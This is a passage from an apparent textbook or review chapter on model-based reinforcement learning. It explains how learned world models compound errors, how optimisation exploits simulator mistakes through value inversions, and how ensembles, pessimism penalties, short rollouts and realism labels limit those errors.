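Here ε is the largest error the model makes in one step, and L is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two nearby states. If the model adds 1 mm of error at every step and L is 1.1, the error after 50 steps can reach about 1.2 metres. If L is below 1, the formula no longer applies, because old errors shrink as new ones arrive. With L = 0.9, the total error never exceeds 10 mm. A pole balanced on its end behaves like the first case, and a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl like the second. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert and Pister,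 2022) compared how the system, the data and the training method influence long-range errors, and found that the system's own dynamics mattered most.

Errors can also grow because a wrong prediction can leave the model predicting from a state unlike any it was trained on. Talvitie (2016) demonstrates this in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* with a game called Shooter. A spaceship fires at three targets, each with a small bullseye that moves from side to side. The model predicts each pixel from the current frame alone, so it can't tell which way a bullseye is moving, but it can predict everything else perfectly.

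Once the model has drawn a bullseye in the wrong place, the frame looks like nothing in its training data, so its next prediction contains more errors. Within a few steps, whole targets disappear. A misplaced bullseye alone might do little harm, since the ship earns points for hitting any part of a target, but losing the targets makes the model useless for planning, even though its one-step error is the lowest possible for a model of its type. Another model of the same type makes the same mistakes on real frames but gives sensible predictions even after a wrong one, so its targets stay in place.

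A one-step test can miss serious damage to a model. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined a published world model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and rebuilt it from the released code and data. Singh scored each model by how much better it predicted than a forecast that nothing would change. After 30% of its connections were deleted, a rebuilt model kept 90% of this advantage one step ahead, but only 39% at 100 steps, or two seconds of walking. By 368 steps, its predictions were worse than the forecast of no change.

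### Errors that optimisation finds

The second process can occur even with short rollouts. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average. The chosen option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its estimate is too high.

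Suppose an agent compares several plans that are all equally good, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. With three plans, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With 30 plans, it is too high by about 2, and with the 1,000 plans that PlaNet drew in each round of its search, by about 3.2. A more thorough search increases the overestimate, even though the model is no less accurate.

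An inflated estimate doesn't necessarily lead to a bad choice. If the errors are about equally large for every plan, the plan with the highest estimate is still the best bet. The agent is more likely to choose badly when some plans have much larger errors than others. Suppose it has ten familiar plans, each worth 1, whose values the model predicts exactly, and ten unfamiliar plans, each worth 0, whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. About 82% of the time, at least one unfamiliar plan will look better than all the familiar ones, and the agent will choose a worthless plan.

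Learned models fit this pattern, since they tend to be least accurate in unfamiliar situations. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) shows two imagined routes between the same points in a maze. One takes seven steps, while the other takes three by passing through a wall. An agent that only minimises route length will choose the second, even if the model is right about almost every other wall.

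Average accuracy is a poor measure of a simulator because it depends on how often each situation occurs in the recordings, and optimisation changes how often the agent meets it. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that an optimiser learns to visit repeatedly. The same problem arises in medicine when researchers use predicted outcomes to decide who should get which treatment. According to Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, it gets much worse when a treatment policy can use many details about each patient, because there are far more policies to choose from.

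### A robot that never imagined falling

Singh's robot shows how optimisation can cause failures when the data has a gap. The released recordings contain 200 seconds of simulated walking and no falls. Singh trained policies inside three rebuilt simulators that had accurately predicted recordings outside their training data. When these policies ran in a separate physics simulation, the robot fell in all 80 episodes under each policy. A policy trained in the original developers' released model fell in only 10% of episodes in the same test.

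The three failed policies scored higher in their own simulators than the better policy did in the released model, with average returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 compared with 2.07. At most 0.2% of imagined episodes in the rebuilt simulators ended in a fall. Their training data contained no falls, so a policy could throw the robot into wild positions without any predicted consequence. The imagined states and commands of the failed policies were about seven times as far from the training data as those of the developers' own walking policy.

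More accurate short-range predictions did not solve the problem, because a model can get better at prediction and still become worse for training policies. Singh made 18 copies of the released model and trained each a little further on data from the physics simulation. All 18 became better at predicting one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed to walk. Singh tested only one robot on flat ground, with a limited training budget and no hardware tests.

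Designers who look only at the simulation may not notice any of this. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a policy for a battle game in which two teams of five heroes attack each other's bases. The policy practised only inside a learned model, in episodes of 1,400 time steps, and Kieto tested it in the real game after every update. In two training runs, it repeatedly climbed to about 30 wins in 60 games and then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. A learning rate six times lower did not prevent this.

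During the collapse, the simulated reward correlated only weakly with real wins (0.23), and no other measurement from inside the simulation did much better. In the real games, kills and deaths fell along with wins, which showed that the heroes had stopped fighting. The model overvalued safely gathering experience points, and the reward included a penalty for dying, so avoiding the enemy scored well in imagination.

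Kieto also measured how the model's errors depended on who was playing. On games like those in its training data, the model predicted about the right number of destroyed towers. On games played by the final policy, the predictions of a model trained before that policy existed were too high by a factor of 1.79. After Kieto trained the model on fresh games and limited how far the policy could drift, the policy won 70.2% of its real games from the easier side of the map, where the opponent always beats a copy of itself. It never won from the other side.

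### When the model reverses a ranking

A model can be badly wrong without misleading the agent. In the earlier fork example, the safe path is worth 1 and the model gives the risky path a 0.5 chance of success, which makes it worth 2.025. If the true chance is 0.8, the risky path is really worth 3.24. The model is far off, but the agent still makes the right choice. Now suppose the true chance is 0.2. The risky path is worth

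0.81 × 5 × 0.2 = 0.81

which is less than the safe path's 1. The model's error is the same size as before, but now it has reversed the ranking, and the agent chooses the worse path. This is a value inversion: the model ranks two policies one way, and the real environment ranks them the other way.

If the agent keeps learning from real experience, it tends to correct this mistake. It takes the risky path, fails four times out of five, and the model's estimate falls. The opposite mistake can last much longer. If the true chance is 0.5 but the model's estimate is 0.2, the agent takes the safe path every time and never collects the evidence that would raise the estimate. An agent that trains in a fixed simulator has no way to correct either mistake.

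Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, use value inversions to define model exploitation. Let J(π) be the average return of policy π in the real environment and Ĵ(π) its average return in the model. The model is exploitable if the available policies include a pair, π and π′, for which

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

The definition adapts an earlier one for reward hacking, and every case of model exploitation can be restated as a case of reward hacking.

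Their main theorem holds for any set of policies that contains an open subset. Roughly, this means the set includes at least one policy along with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from it. On such a set, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the real environment does, or either the model or the environment gives every policy the same value. The theorem covers the set of all policies that choose actions from the current state alone. It also covers the subset of these within any chosen margin of the best, so limiting the search to good policies doesn't remove the problem.

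A model could differ from the true ranking of policies without reversing any pair. It might give equal values to two policies that really differ, but never put a worse policy above a better one. The theorem is therefore not circular. It shows that, for rich sets of policies, a model that misses some differences must also reverse others, unless it gives every policy the same value.

### Why some pair is always the wrong way round

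The proof looks at how a policy's value changes as its action probabilities change slightly. Suppose an agent passes two forks in every episode. It takes the risk at the first with probability p and at the second with probability q. In reality, always taking the risk at either fork would add 1 to the return. The model is right about the first fork but predicts a gain of 2 at the second. Apart from a constant, the two values are

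J = p + q

Ĵ = p + 2q

If the agent lowers p by 0.03 and raises q by 0.02, the real value changes by −0.03 + 0.02 = −0.01, while the value predicted by the model changes by −0.03 + 0.04 = +0.01. The new policy is therefore worse, even though the model predicts an improvement.

A value function's gradient points in the direction in which the value rises fastest. Here the real gradient is (1, 1) and the model's is (1, 2). Whenever two gradients point in different directions, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, which creates an inversion. To rule out inversions, the gradients must point the same way throughout the open subset. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that the model must then rank all policies correctly, including those outside the subset. This follows because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and such a function's behaviour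 in one small region determines its behaviour everywhere.

The two forks also show how little the theorem can mean in practice. The model is exploitable, but taking both risks is the best policy both in the model and in reality, so an agent that optimises fully in the model still chooses correctly. The theorem guarantees only that a wrongly ranked pair exists, not that the agent will come across it or that the difference will be large enough to matter.

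Even an imperfect model can be impossible to exploit if the problem is simple enough. With only the original fork, a model that predicts a 0.3 chance of success when the true chance is 0.5 still ranks every mixture of the two paths correctly, because taking the risk more often is better both in the model and in reality. With two forks, the model must also get the size of one gain relative to the other exactly right. An agent that makes hundreds of decisions would need a model that gets all such trade-offs right, which no learned model is likely to do. For finite lists of policies, the theorem gives no guarantee either way, and nobody has found a general test for whether a list is safe.

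### How far ahead is safe?

Since small inversions are almost unavoidable, a more useful question is how large they can get. The answer starts with the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on exploration published in 2002. It limits how far a policy's value in the model can be from its real value. Lobel and Parr found the tightest possible version. If the model knows the rewards, and all of them lie between 0 and 1, the difference is at most

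B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)d)

Here h is the effective horizon, which is also the highest possible return. The error d is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces for any state and action, so d = 0.01 corresponds to the 99% overlap described earlier.

The older version of the lemma limits the value error to h(h − 1)d, which grows too quickly. At a horizon of 101 and a model error of 0.01, that limit is 101, the entire possible return, while the tight version gives 50.5. The older proof counts another 1% of all the probability as misplaced at every step, even when most of it is already in the wrong place. Lobel and Parr count only 1% of the probability that is still correctly placed.

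A simple case reaches the limit exactly. A robot stands on a platform and earns 1 for every step it stays there. The left button is safe, but the right button has a 1% chance of tipping the robot off for good, after which it earns nothing. The model swaps the two buttons but is otherwise correct, so a robot that follows it always presses right. With an effective horizon of 11, always pressing left is worth 11 and always pressing right is worth 10, so the robot loses 1. With a horizon of 101, it loses 50.5 from the same 1% error, which is half of what it could have earned.

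Bhamidipaty and colleagues use this result to calculate a safe horizon. They ignore an inversion unless both gaps are larger than some tolerance e, which means that the real environment prefers one policy by more than e and the model prefers the other by more than e. In that case, the model must be wrong by more than e about at least one of the two policies. If B is no larger than e, such an inversion cannot happen. Solving for the horizon gives

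H = ((1 + e) + √((1 − e)² + 4e/d)) / 2

Any effective horizon up to H is safe in this sense. With e = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√d. An error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps and an error of 0.0001 gives 101, so cutting the error a hundredfold extends the horizon only about tenfold.

That comparison is a little stricter on long horizons, because a tolerance of 1 is about 9% of the possible return at 11 steps but only 1% at 101. If the tolerance is instead a tenth of the possible return at every horizon, the same two errors allow horizons of about 12 and 1,112 steps, so the safe horizon grows almost in proportion to accuracy.

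With rewards between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 1 and the effective horizon of about 333 steps in Dreamer's third version, the guarantee would require a model error of no more than about nine in a million for every state and action. Dreamer works well without it. A designer could shorten the horizon by lowering the discount factor. Bhamidipaty and colleagues note that theoretical work from 2015 recommends this when data is scarce. But the agent then gives up distant rewards, as the agent at the fork did when it turned down a good risk with a discount factor of 0.5.

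The formula gives the worst case, and actual inversions can be much smaller. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared the two in small examples with three states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. In one, the model's error was 0.81 and the formula's upper limit on the inversion was 8.79, but the largest actual inversion was 0.66. In another, the error was smaller (0.64) but the inversion was larger (4.35). The size of an inversion evidently depends on where the errors are as well as how large they are.

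The formula is also of little use for most of the agents described so far. The theorems cover environments with a finite number of states that the agent can see completely, whereas a robot's joints can take any angle. And d measures how much probability the model puts in the wrong place, regardless of how far off that place is. If a ball will certainly land at one spot and the model gives all its probability to a spot one millimetre away, d is 1. With a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is then only two steps, even though the prediction may be good enough to catch the ball.

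The gap between imagined and real results isn't always large. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes an agent that improves its planned actions by following the gradient of the predicted return, which should make it good at finding the model's errors. On the Acrobot pendulum task, its predicted and actual returns differed only slightly across 30 test episodes. The agent plans only a short way ahead and replans at every step, which probably gives small errors little time to grow. The researchers caution that their models of other environments may be less accurate.

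## What keeps imagined plans close to reality?

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the whole simulator more random, which also made it harder to learn in. Later methods are more selective. Some limit how far the agent can rely on the model or depart from familiar behaviour, while others detect and correct the model's errors.

### Short rollouts from real situations

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO). The agent stores the real situations it has been in, picks one at random and runs the model forward from there for only k steps, so the model's errors can build up over only k steps, however long the task is. Sutton's Dyna did the same with k = 1. Unlike the safe-horizon theorem, which limits how far ahead the agent counts rewards, MBPO limits only how long the model runs, and a value function estimates the rest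 of the return.

Janner and colleagues first derived a worst-case guarantee under which the best rollout length was zero, which means not using the model at all. They had assumed that the model would get much worse as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. They then measured the errors and found that they did grow, but more slowly for models trained on more data. A guarantee based on the measured growth could justify short rollouts.

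On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as the model-free algorithm SAC did after 3 million. MBPO uses SAC to train its policy, but adds imagined experience and makes many more updates per real step. SAC with only the extra updates learned just slightly faster than usual, so most of the speedup came from the imagined experience.

For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best results came from lengthening rollouts from one step to 15 during training, but one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but trained a worse policy, and at 500 steps the agent could not learn effectively. With short rollouts, the policy's returns in the model closely tracked its real returns, so it didn't seem to be exploiting the model's errors.

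Short rollouts are not always enough. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) tested MBPO on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a similar set of simulated robots, with the settings that had worked before. On six of them, MBPO failed to improve its policy at all. MBPO without the imagined experience is SAC, so the researchers attributed the failures to that experience. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) investigated the failures using one-step rollouts, which rules out accumulated error as the cause. Simple changes fixed the problem in one representative task.

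### Five models instead of one

A short rollout can still pass through a situation unlike anything in the model's training data. One way to detect this is to train several models and check whether their predictions agree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) uses this approach in PETS, an agent that plans at decision time.

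PETS trains five networks, each on a different random sample of the recorded steps. Each sample is as large as the original record but repeats some steps and leaves out others. The networks learn similar predictions where there is plenty of data, but their predictions may differ where there is little.

Each network predicts a probability distribution, so comparing their predictions helps distinguish randomness in the outcome from a lack of knowledge. If all five predict a 50% chance that a coin will land heads, they agree that the outcome is uncertain, and more data would not help. If one predicts 90% and another 20%, at least one of them is wrong, and more tosses would show which.

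To evaluate a plan, PETS runs 20 imagined copies of the agent, divided among the five models, and averages their rewards. A plan that works only because of one model's mistake therefore loses most of its advantage. On a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, PETS needed an eighth as much experience as SAC and 1/125 as much as PPO. In tests of different kinds of model, ensembles that also predicted distributions did best on every task except the simplest, and a single network with one fixed prediction did worst. PETS needs more computation than a single model would, because it trains five networks and runs many more rollouts for every decision.

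PETS averages the returns its models predict for a plan and doesn't subtract anything when they disagree. Suppose five models predict that an unfamiliar plan will return 9, 9, 8, 2 and 2, while a familiar plan is worth 4. An agent with only the first model expects 9 from the unfamiliar plan. An agent that averages all five expects 6 and still chooses the unfamiliar plan, even though two of the models predict that it will return less than the familiar one.

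### Subtracting a penalty for ignorance

The difference between the models matters most when an agent learns only from recordings and can't correct its mistakes by acting. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, therefore made the agent pessimistic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the general form of such a penalty:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here r is the predicted reward, u measures the model's uncertainty, often by how much the models in an ensemble disagree, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOPO subtracts a larger penalty as uncertainty grows. MOReL instead sets an uncertainty threshold, and *Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection* (2025) explains that an agent that crosses it enters a "halt state" and receives a fixed penalty.

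The penalty normally applies at each step, but the five predicted returns show the effect. Their standard deviation is

√((3² + 3² + 2² + 4² + 4²) / 5) ≈ 3.3

With λ = 1, the unfamiliar plan's score falls from 6 to about 2.7, so the agent chooses the familiar plan, which scores 4. With λ = 0.5, the unfamiliar plan scores about 4.4, so the agent still chooses it. The recordings alone don't show which value of λ is right.

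Researchers often choose such settings by testing policies in the real environment, even though the method is supposed to learn without it. To account for these tests, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, measured how good a policy someone could pick after a given number of trial episodes. They trained 20 policies per method, with settings drawn from the ranges in the original papers.

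MOPO, MOReL and a successor called COMBO did badly outside the simulated walking and running tasks they were designed for. On the other datasets, which included mazes, a kitchen and handling a pen, none of the three ranked higher than sixth out of ten methods. They also failed to beat plain imitation of the recordings, regardless of the number of trial episodes allowed. The world model was only part of the problem. When Jackson and colleagues kept MOPO's model but replaced the algorithm that trained the policy, the combination beat the older model-based methods on six of nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three.

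Newer pessimistic methods have improved on the originals. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on 12 walking and running datasets, where a score of 100 represents expert performance. MOPO averaged 70.3, while VIPO, a newer pessimistic method, had the highest average at 83.6. But the paper's own agent, NEUBAY, scored 80.1 without any penalty.

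### The price of pessimism

Pessimism can rule out a good action because nobody has tried it. In the example, three of the five models predict that the unfamiliar plan is worth at least twice as much as the familiar one. Suppose the agent has ten attempts, considers the five models equally likely and would learn the unfamiliar plan's true return by trying it once. Always choosing the familiar plan gives a total return of 40. Trying the unfamiliar plan first and then keeping the better one gives an average total of about 67. The agent risks only two points on the first attempt. Pessimism would make more sense if a bad outcome could break the robot.

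NEUBAY learns to experiment in this way. It trains 100 models and uses one of them throughout each imagined rollout. Its policy has a memory, so it can learn to infer from early results what kind of environment it is in and adapt.

Ni and colleagues first demonstrated the idea with a choice between two options. The recordings contained only the first option, which gave a reward half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent always chose the first option, even when the second was better. Without a penalty, the agent briefly tried the second option and then settled on the better of the two. It did slightly worse than the agent with the penalty when the second option was bad.

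Without a penalty, however, the value function can greatly overestimate actions that aren't in the recordings. NEUBAY relies less on those estimates by using long rollouts. At a discount factor of 0.99, the value estimate at the end of a rollout has a weight of 95% after five steps, but 13% after 200. A rollout stops early if the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recordings. Many rollouts ran for 64 to 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues stopped rollouts at a much smaller difference between predictions, the average score on the 12 datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

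NEUBAY and MBPO differ in ways that may explain why MBPO succeeded with short rollouts. MBPO keeps collecting real experience, which can correct its value function, and its tests of long rollouts used a fixed length. NEUBAY continues a rollout only where its models roughly agree. Its networks also limit how far the predicted state can move in one step, which stops errors from growing exponentially.

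The large ensemble takes a lot of compute, and reducing it to five models lowered the average score to 65.9. Adding a small penalty made almost no difference on average, while the largest penalty tested lowered the score to 57.4. But the effect varied widely between datasets, and on one set of Hopper recordings a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. NEUBAY did relatively well when the recorded behaviour was poor, and worse when it was fairly good but covered a narrow range of situations. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset in the real environment, so even this agent did not rely on recordings alone.

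All these uses of an ensemble assume that the models will disagree where they are wrong. But networks with the same design and training data can make the same mistake. If nobody in the Minecraft recordings pours water on lava, all five models might predict that nothing will happen. The disagreement and the penalty would then both be zero. Training can also make the models too similar. In Wong's version of Dreamer, the members of an ensemble quickly converged on nearly identical predictions. He had used their disagreement to encourage exploration, and removing this incentive made little difference.

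### Staying close to recorded behaviour

Dreamer 4 avoids the need to estimate uncertainty by penalising unfamiliar behaviour directly. Before imagination training, Hafner and colleagues make a frozen copy of the policy that has learned to imitate human players. They then add this term to the loss of the policy they are training:

0.3 × KL[π ‖ π_prior]

The copy is π_prior, and KL measures the difference between two distributions. Earlier versions of Dreamer also used it to train their world models. The order of the two policies matters. Suppose there are only two actions, and the players chose one of them 1% of the time while the new policy chooses it 50% of the time. The divergence is 1.61, which adds 0.48 to the loss. If the players chose it 50% of the time and the new policy chooses it 1% of the time, the divergence is 0.64, which adds 0.19. The loss therefore penalizes the agent more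 for adopting an action the players rarely took than for nearly abandoning one they often took.

The policy prior in MuZero's search offers similar protection. Dreamer 4 still improved on imitation during imagination training with the penalty in place, although that improvement doesn't show how much the penalty helped. Like other forms of pessimism, the penalty also discourages useful actions that players almost never took.

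Dreamer 4's other safeguard is to add slight noise to past frames during generation, which protects the predictions rather than the policy. In training, each frame in a sequence receives its own level of noise, so the network learns to predict from imperfect histories and can cope with the noise added later. The added noise can slow the build-up of errors, but it can't teach the model the result of an action it has never seen.

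### Training a policy to find the simulator's mistakes

Designers can look for the model's errors instead of keeping the agent away from them. Dann and colleagues treat simulator training as a game between a policy and a model. The policy maximises the difference between the simulated and real value of its behaviour, and the model minimises the largest such difference.

Checking every policy is impractical, so they replace the policy's goal with an ordinary reinforcement learning task. The policy acts in the real environment, but its reward at each step is the size of the simulator's error there. They proved that

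largest value error ≤ γLE

where E is the highest discounted total of errors that any policy can collect, and L is the most that the value expected after an action can change per unit of distance between states. If L is 2, γ is 0.99 and no policy can collect more than 0.5, the simulator can't misjudge any policy's value by more than 0.99.

A third network, the critic, estimates the errors. It learns to give real outcomes higher scores than simulated ones, with a limit on how quickly its score can change between nearby states. The difference in scores estimates how far the simulated outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. Unlike the safe-horizon formula, this measure treats a simulated outcome close to the real one as a small error. In each round, the policy collects real data where the errors are large, and the critic and the model train on that data.

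Dann and colleagues first tested the method in a simple world where an agent must pass through a gap in a wall while wind pushes it down. Random play rarely reached the gap, so the first simulator got the wind wrong. The critic detected the error, later rounds collected data at the gap, and the final simulator predicted the wind correctly.

They then used five simulated machines whose training data contained few sudden changes, such as a foot hitting the ground or a joint reaching its limit. The table shows prediction errors, so lower is better.

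| Environment | All situations, ordinary training | All situations, new method | Sudden changes, ordinary training | Sudden changes, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 |
| Reacher | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.100 |
| Hopper | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 |
| Swimmer | 0.282 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.205 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 |

The pendulum's simulator became less accurate overall but more than twice as accurate in the difficult situations. However, the ordinary models trained only on the original data, while the new method could collect more where it was needed, so any sensible way of collecting the missing data would probably have produced some of the improvement.

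A second experiment gave both methods one million real steps. In the comparison method, a SAC agent collected data while pursuing the task's normal reward, and the model trained on that data in the usual way. Dann and colleagues then trained a new policy entirely inside each finished simulator. This was much like the test that the world models of strong Atari agents had failed. The policies from the new simulators came close to the best possible real score on all four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging it up, swinging up a pendulum and reaching for a target. The policies from the ordinary simulators failed on three of them.

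These tasks are simple, and the comparison changed both how the data were collected and how the model learned from them. The method also needs the real environment, where it deliberately sends an agent to places the learned simulator predicts badly. That is harmless when the environment is itself a computer simulation, but it could be dangerous with a car or a heavy robot.

### Asking which outcome looks real

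People can often tell that an event is impossible without trying it. RENEW, a method from Bhamidipaty and colleagues, uses such judgements to repair a simulator without new recordings. A labeller sees two imagined outcomes and picks the more realistic one. The question must be about realism rather than success, because someone asked which route through a maze is better might choose a short one that goes through a wall.

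The labels train the world model directly. If the model gives two outcomes the probabilities p₁ and p₂, RENEW takes the predicted chance that a labeller will prefer the first to be

p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

Suppose the model gives a 60% chance that an agent will pass through a wall and a 20% chance that it will stop. The predicted chance that the labeller will prefer stopping is then 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 25%. If the labeller prefers stopping, training makes stopping more likely in the model and passing through the wall less likely.

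RENEW trains an ensemble of three models and draws more of its comparisons from situations where they disagree, because most comparisons would otherwise be wasted on situations the model already predicts well. It repeats the process over several rounds, measuring the disagreement again each time.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested this on mazes, starting with models that had each learned from 500 recorded moves. With 1,600 labels, RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2% in 10 × 10 mazes and from 87.9% to 94.9% in 20 × 20 mazes. The same number of labels for randomly chosen situations raised it to 93.2% in both maze sizes.

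In Sokoban, RENEW lowered the model's error from 0.038 to 0.026, while 100,000 labels for random situations raised it to 0.043, possibly by overwriting correct predictions. On a 3 × 3 sliding-tile puzzle, RENEW's final error was about half that of random selection. Its advantage was less reliable when the state could vary continuously. When each question offered the number of candidate outcomes that had worked best in the puzzles, random selection did better than RENEW on both Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, and the Acrobot pendulum.

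Preferences contain much less information than recordings. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that a model learning simple puzzles from scratch needed around a million preference labels to match one trained on 1,000 recorded moves. Repairing an existing model takes far fewer labels. However, a program that knew the correct outcome supplied every label in these experiments, and human labellers would make mistakes, especially when the difference is subtle. The researchers measured prediction errors and disagreement, but did not test whether policies trained in the repaired models performed better.

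RENEW could in principle use knowledge that is missing from the recordings. For example, a Minecraft player knows what water does to lava even if no recording shows it. But the labeller can choose only between outcomes that the model generates, and RENEW most often requests labels for situations where its three models' predictions differ. If all three confidently predict that the lava will stay as it is, RENEW may never request a label for that situation.

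## Can model errors change what an agent pursues?

An imagined return combines three predictions: what will happen, how much reward it will bring, and how much more reward will follow after the rollout ends (the value). Most of the safeguards described so far deal with errors about what will happen. Errors about reward and value can do a different kind of harm because those predictions determine which outcomes the agent learns to seek. For example, a Minecraft agent looking for iron can take a bad route because of a false prediction about lava, but it can stop looking for iron if its reward predictions are wrong.

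### From a wrong prediction to a reinforced action

Dreamer 4 shows how a sensible choice of training data could cause a model to mispredict what will happen. To teach the agent 20 Minecraft tasks, Hafner and colleagues drew half of their training sequences from the full set of recordings and half from moments when a player completed one of the tasks. The agent learned to imitate only the successful half. A simulator trained only on that half would have had few examples of failed attempts.

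Suppose a player can reach some iron by jumping across lava, which takes 40 steps and works 30% of the time, or by walking around it, which takes 200 steps and always works. With a reward of 1 and Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997, the jump is worth 0.3 × 0.997⁴⁰ ≈ 0.27 and the walk 0.997²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55. But recordings that end with iron contain only the jumps that worked. A simulator trained on them would predict that every jump succeeds. The imagined return for jumping would then rise to 0.89, so imagination training would reinforce jumping.

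Hafner and colleagues avoided this by training the frame predictor only on the unselected half. They also hid the task from the predictor, which prevents a related error. Otherwise, the network could learn that iron tends to appear when the task is to mine iron, whatever the player does. Digging and standing still would then have similar imagined returns.

A world model can simulate events correctly and still predict the wrong reward. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) describes a simulated wheel loader controlled by the third version of Dreamer. The loader earned a small, steady reward for moving rocks towards a dump truck, plus separate rewards for picking them up and for dumping them in. The reward predictor often missed the reward for dumping. In imagination, a load tipped into the truck therefore earned little more than one tipped beside it, so training reinforced carrying rocks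 to the truck but not getting them in. The trained loader frequently dropped its rocks outside the truck. In another test, a robot arm had to complete three tasks in order. The predictor did not reliably detect the end of the second task, and the arm never got past the first.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the usual training loss encourages such omissions. If a reward of 1 arrives at step 4, predicting zero throughout gives a squared error of 1. Predicting the reward one step late gives an error of 2, because the prediction is wrong at both steps 4 and 5. Predicting zero is therefore safer when the reward's timing is hard to determine. This arithmetic applies only loosely to Dreamer, because its third version trains the reward predictor on probabilities rather than squared errors.

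To fix this, they spread each reward over neighbouring steps before training, keeping the total the same. This clearly improved performance with the loader, the arm and a robot hand. In Crafter, however, two of the three ways of spreading rewards made the agent worse, even though the predictor predicted more of the real rewards. The researchers think the predictor also began to predict rewards that never came.

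When a rollout is short, the value function must estimate the rest of the return. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studies agents such as MOPO, which learn from short rollouts that start in recorded states. Some states are so far from the recorded ones that the agent can reach them only on the last step of a rollout. The agent never acts from these states, so training never corrects their values, but it still uses them to update the values of earlier states.

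Suppose a familiar action is worth 10, while another action leads to one of these edge states. The edge state is really worth 5, but its untrained estimate happens to be 50. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no immediate reward, the agent values the second action at 0.99 × 50 = 49.5 and learns to take it. Sims and colleagues observed agents that appeared to seek out such states.

The strongest evidence is that the agents failed completely in most environments when given a perfect simulator, which should have helped them. MOPO's penalty depends on the model's uncertainty, so with a perfect model the penalty vanished and nothing limited the value estimates. In a walking task without the penalty, the estimates exploded to levels that would have required rewards of around 100 million, but the rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10. Sims and colleagues conclude that the older pessimistic methods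 had mostly been suppressing value errors by accident. Their own method applies pessimism directly to the value estimates, and it still works when the simulator is perfect.

Correcting the world model could stop the agent from jumping at lava, because it is still pursuing iron and has only chosen a bad way to get it. The loader has learned to pursue a different goal, rocks near the truck, and a better simulation of falling rocks would not change that. How soon a correction takes effect depends on how the agent uses its model. A planner that consults the model before each move can change course as soon as the prediction is corrected. A policy trained in imagination runs no simulation when it acts, so it would keep jumping until it had trained in the corrected model.

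### Aiming for states that cannot be reached

Some planners first choose a target state and then work out how to reach it. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, tested such planners in a grid game where the agent must cross a field of lava, find a sword and a shield, and then defeat a monster. A generative network generates the target states. Some can never occur, such as a board with no agent on it. Others are possible in the game but can't be reached from the current state. For example, an agent that has the sword can't drop it, so it can never return to a state without the sword.

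In one planner, about 3% of proposed targets were permanently impossible and about 5% were out of reach from the present situation. If 8% of targets are unreachable and a plan uses five chosen at random, about a third of plans will include at least one unreachable target. The share could be higher in practice, because a planner picks the route that looks best, and an impossible shortcut may look better than any real route.

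Zhao and colleagues added a network that estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach a target. Its estimate for the current state is one more than for the next state. The count is zero at the target and infinite if the episode ends first. For an impossible target, training keeps raising the estimate until the planner can reject the target as unreachable.

This works only if the network trains on impossible targets, but agents usually learn from targets they have reached. Half of the training targets therefore came from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from the generator. For example, an old episode in which the agent found the shield first can teach an agent holding only the sword that it cannot reach a state with only the shield.

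The researchers added this evaluator to three kinds of agent. Skipper plans a path through a graph of candidate states, LEAP searches for a chain of subgoals, and Dyna learns from single imagined steps. With the evaluator, Skipper and LEAP chose impossible targets less often and did better on levels they had not seen. Dyna used it to discard imagined steps whose outcome looked unreachable, which improved its value estimates and its play. The tests used small grid worlds, where the researchers could calculate which targets were reachable.

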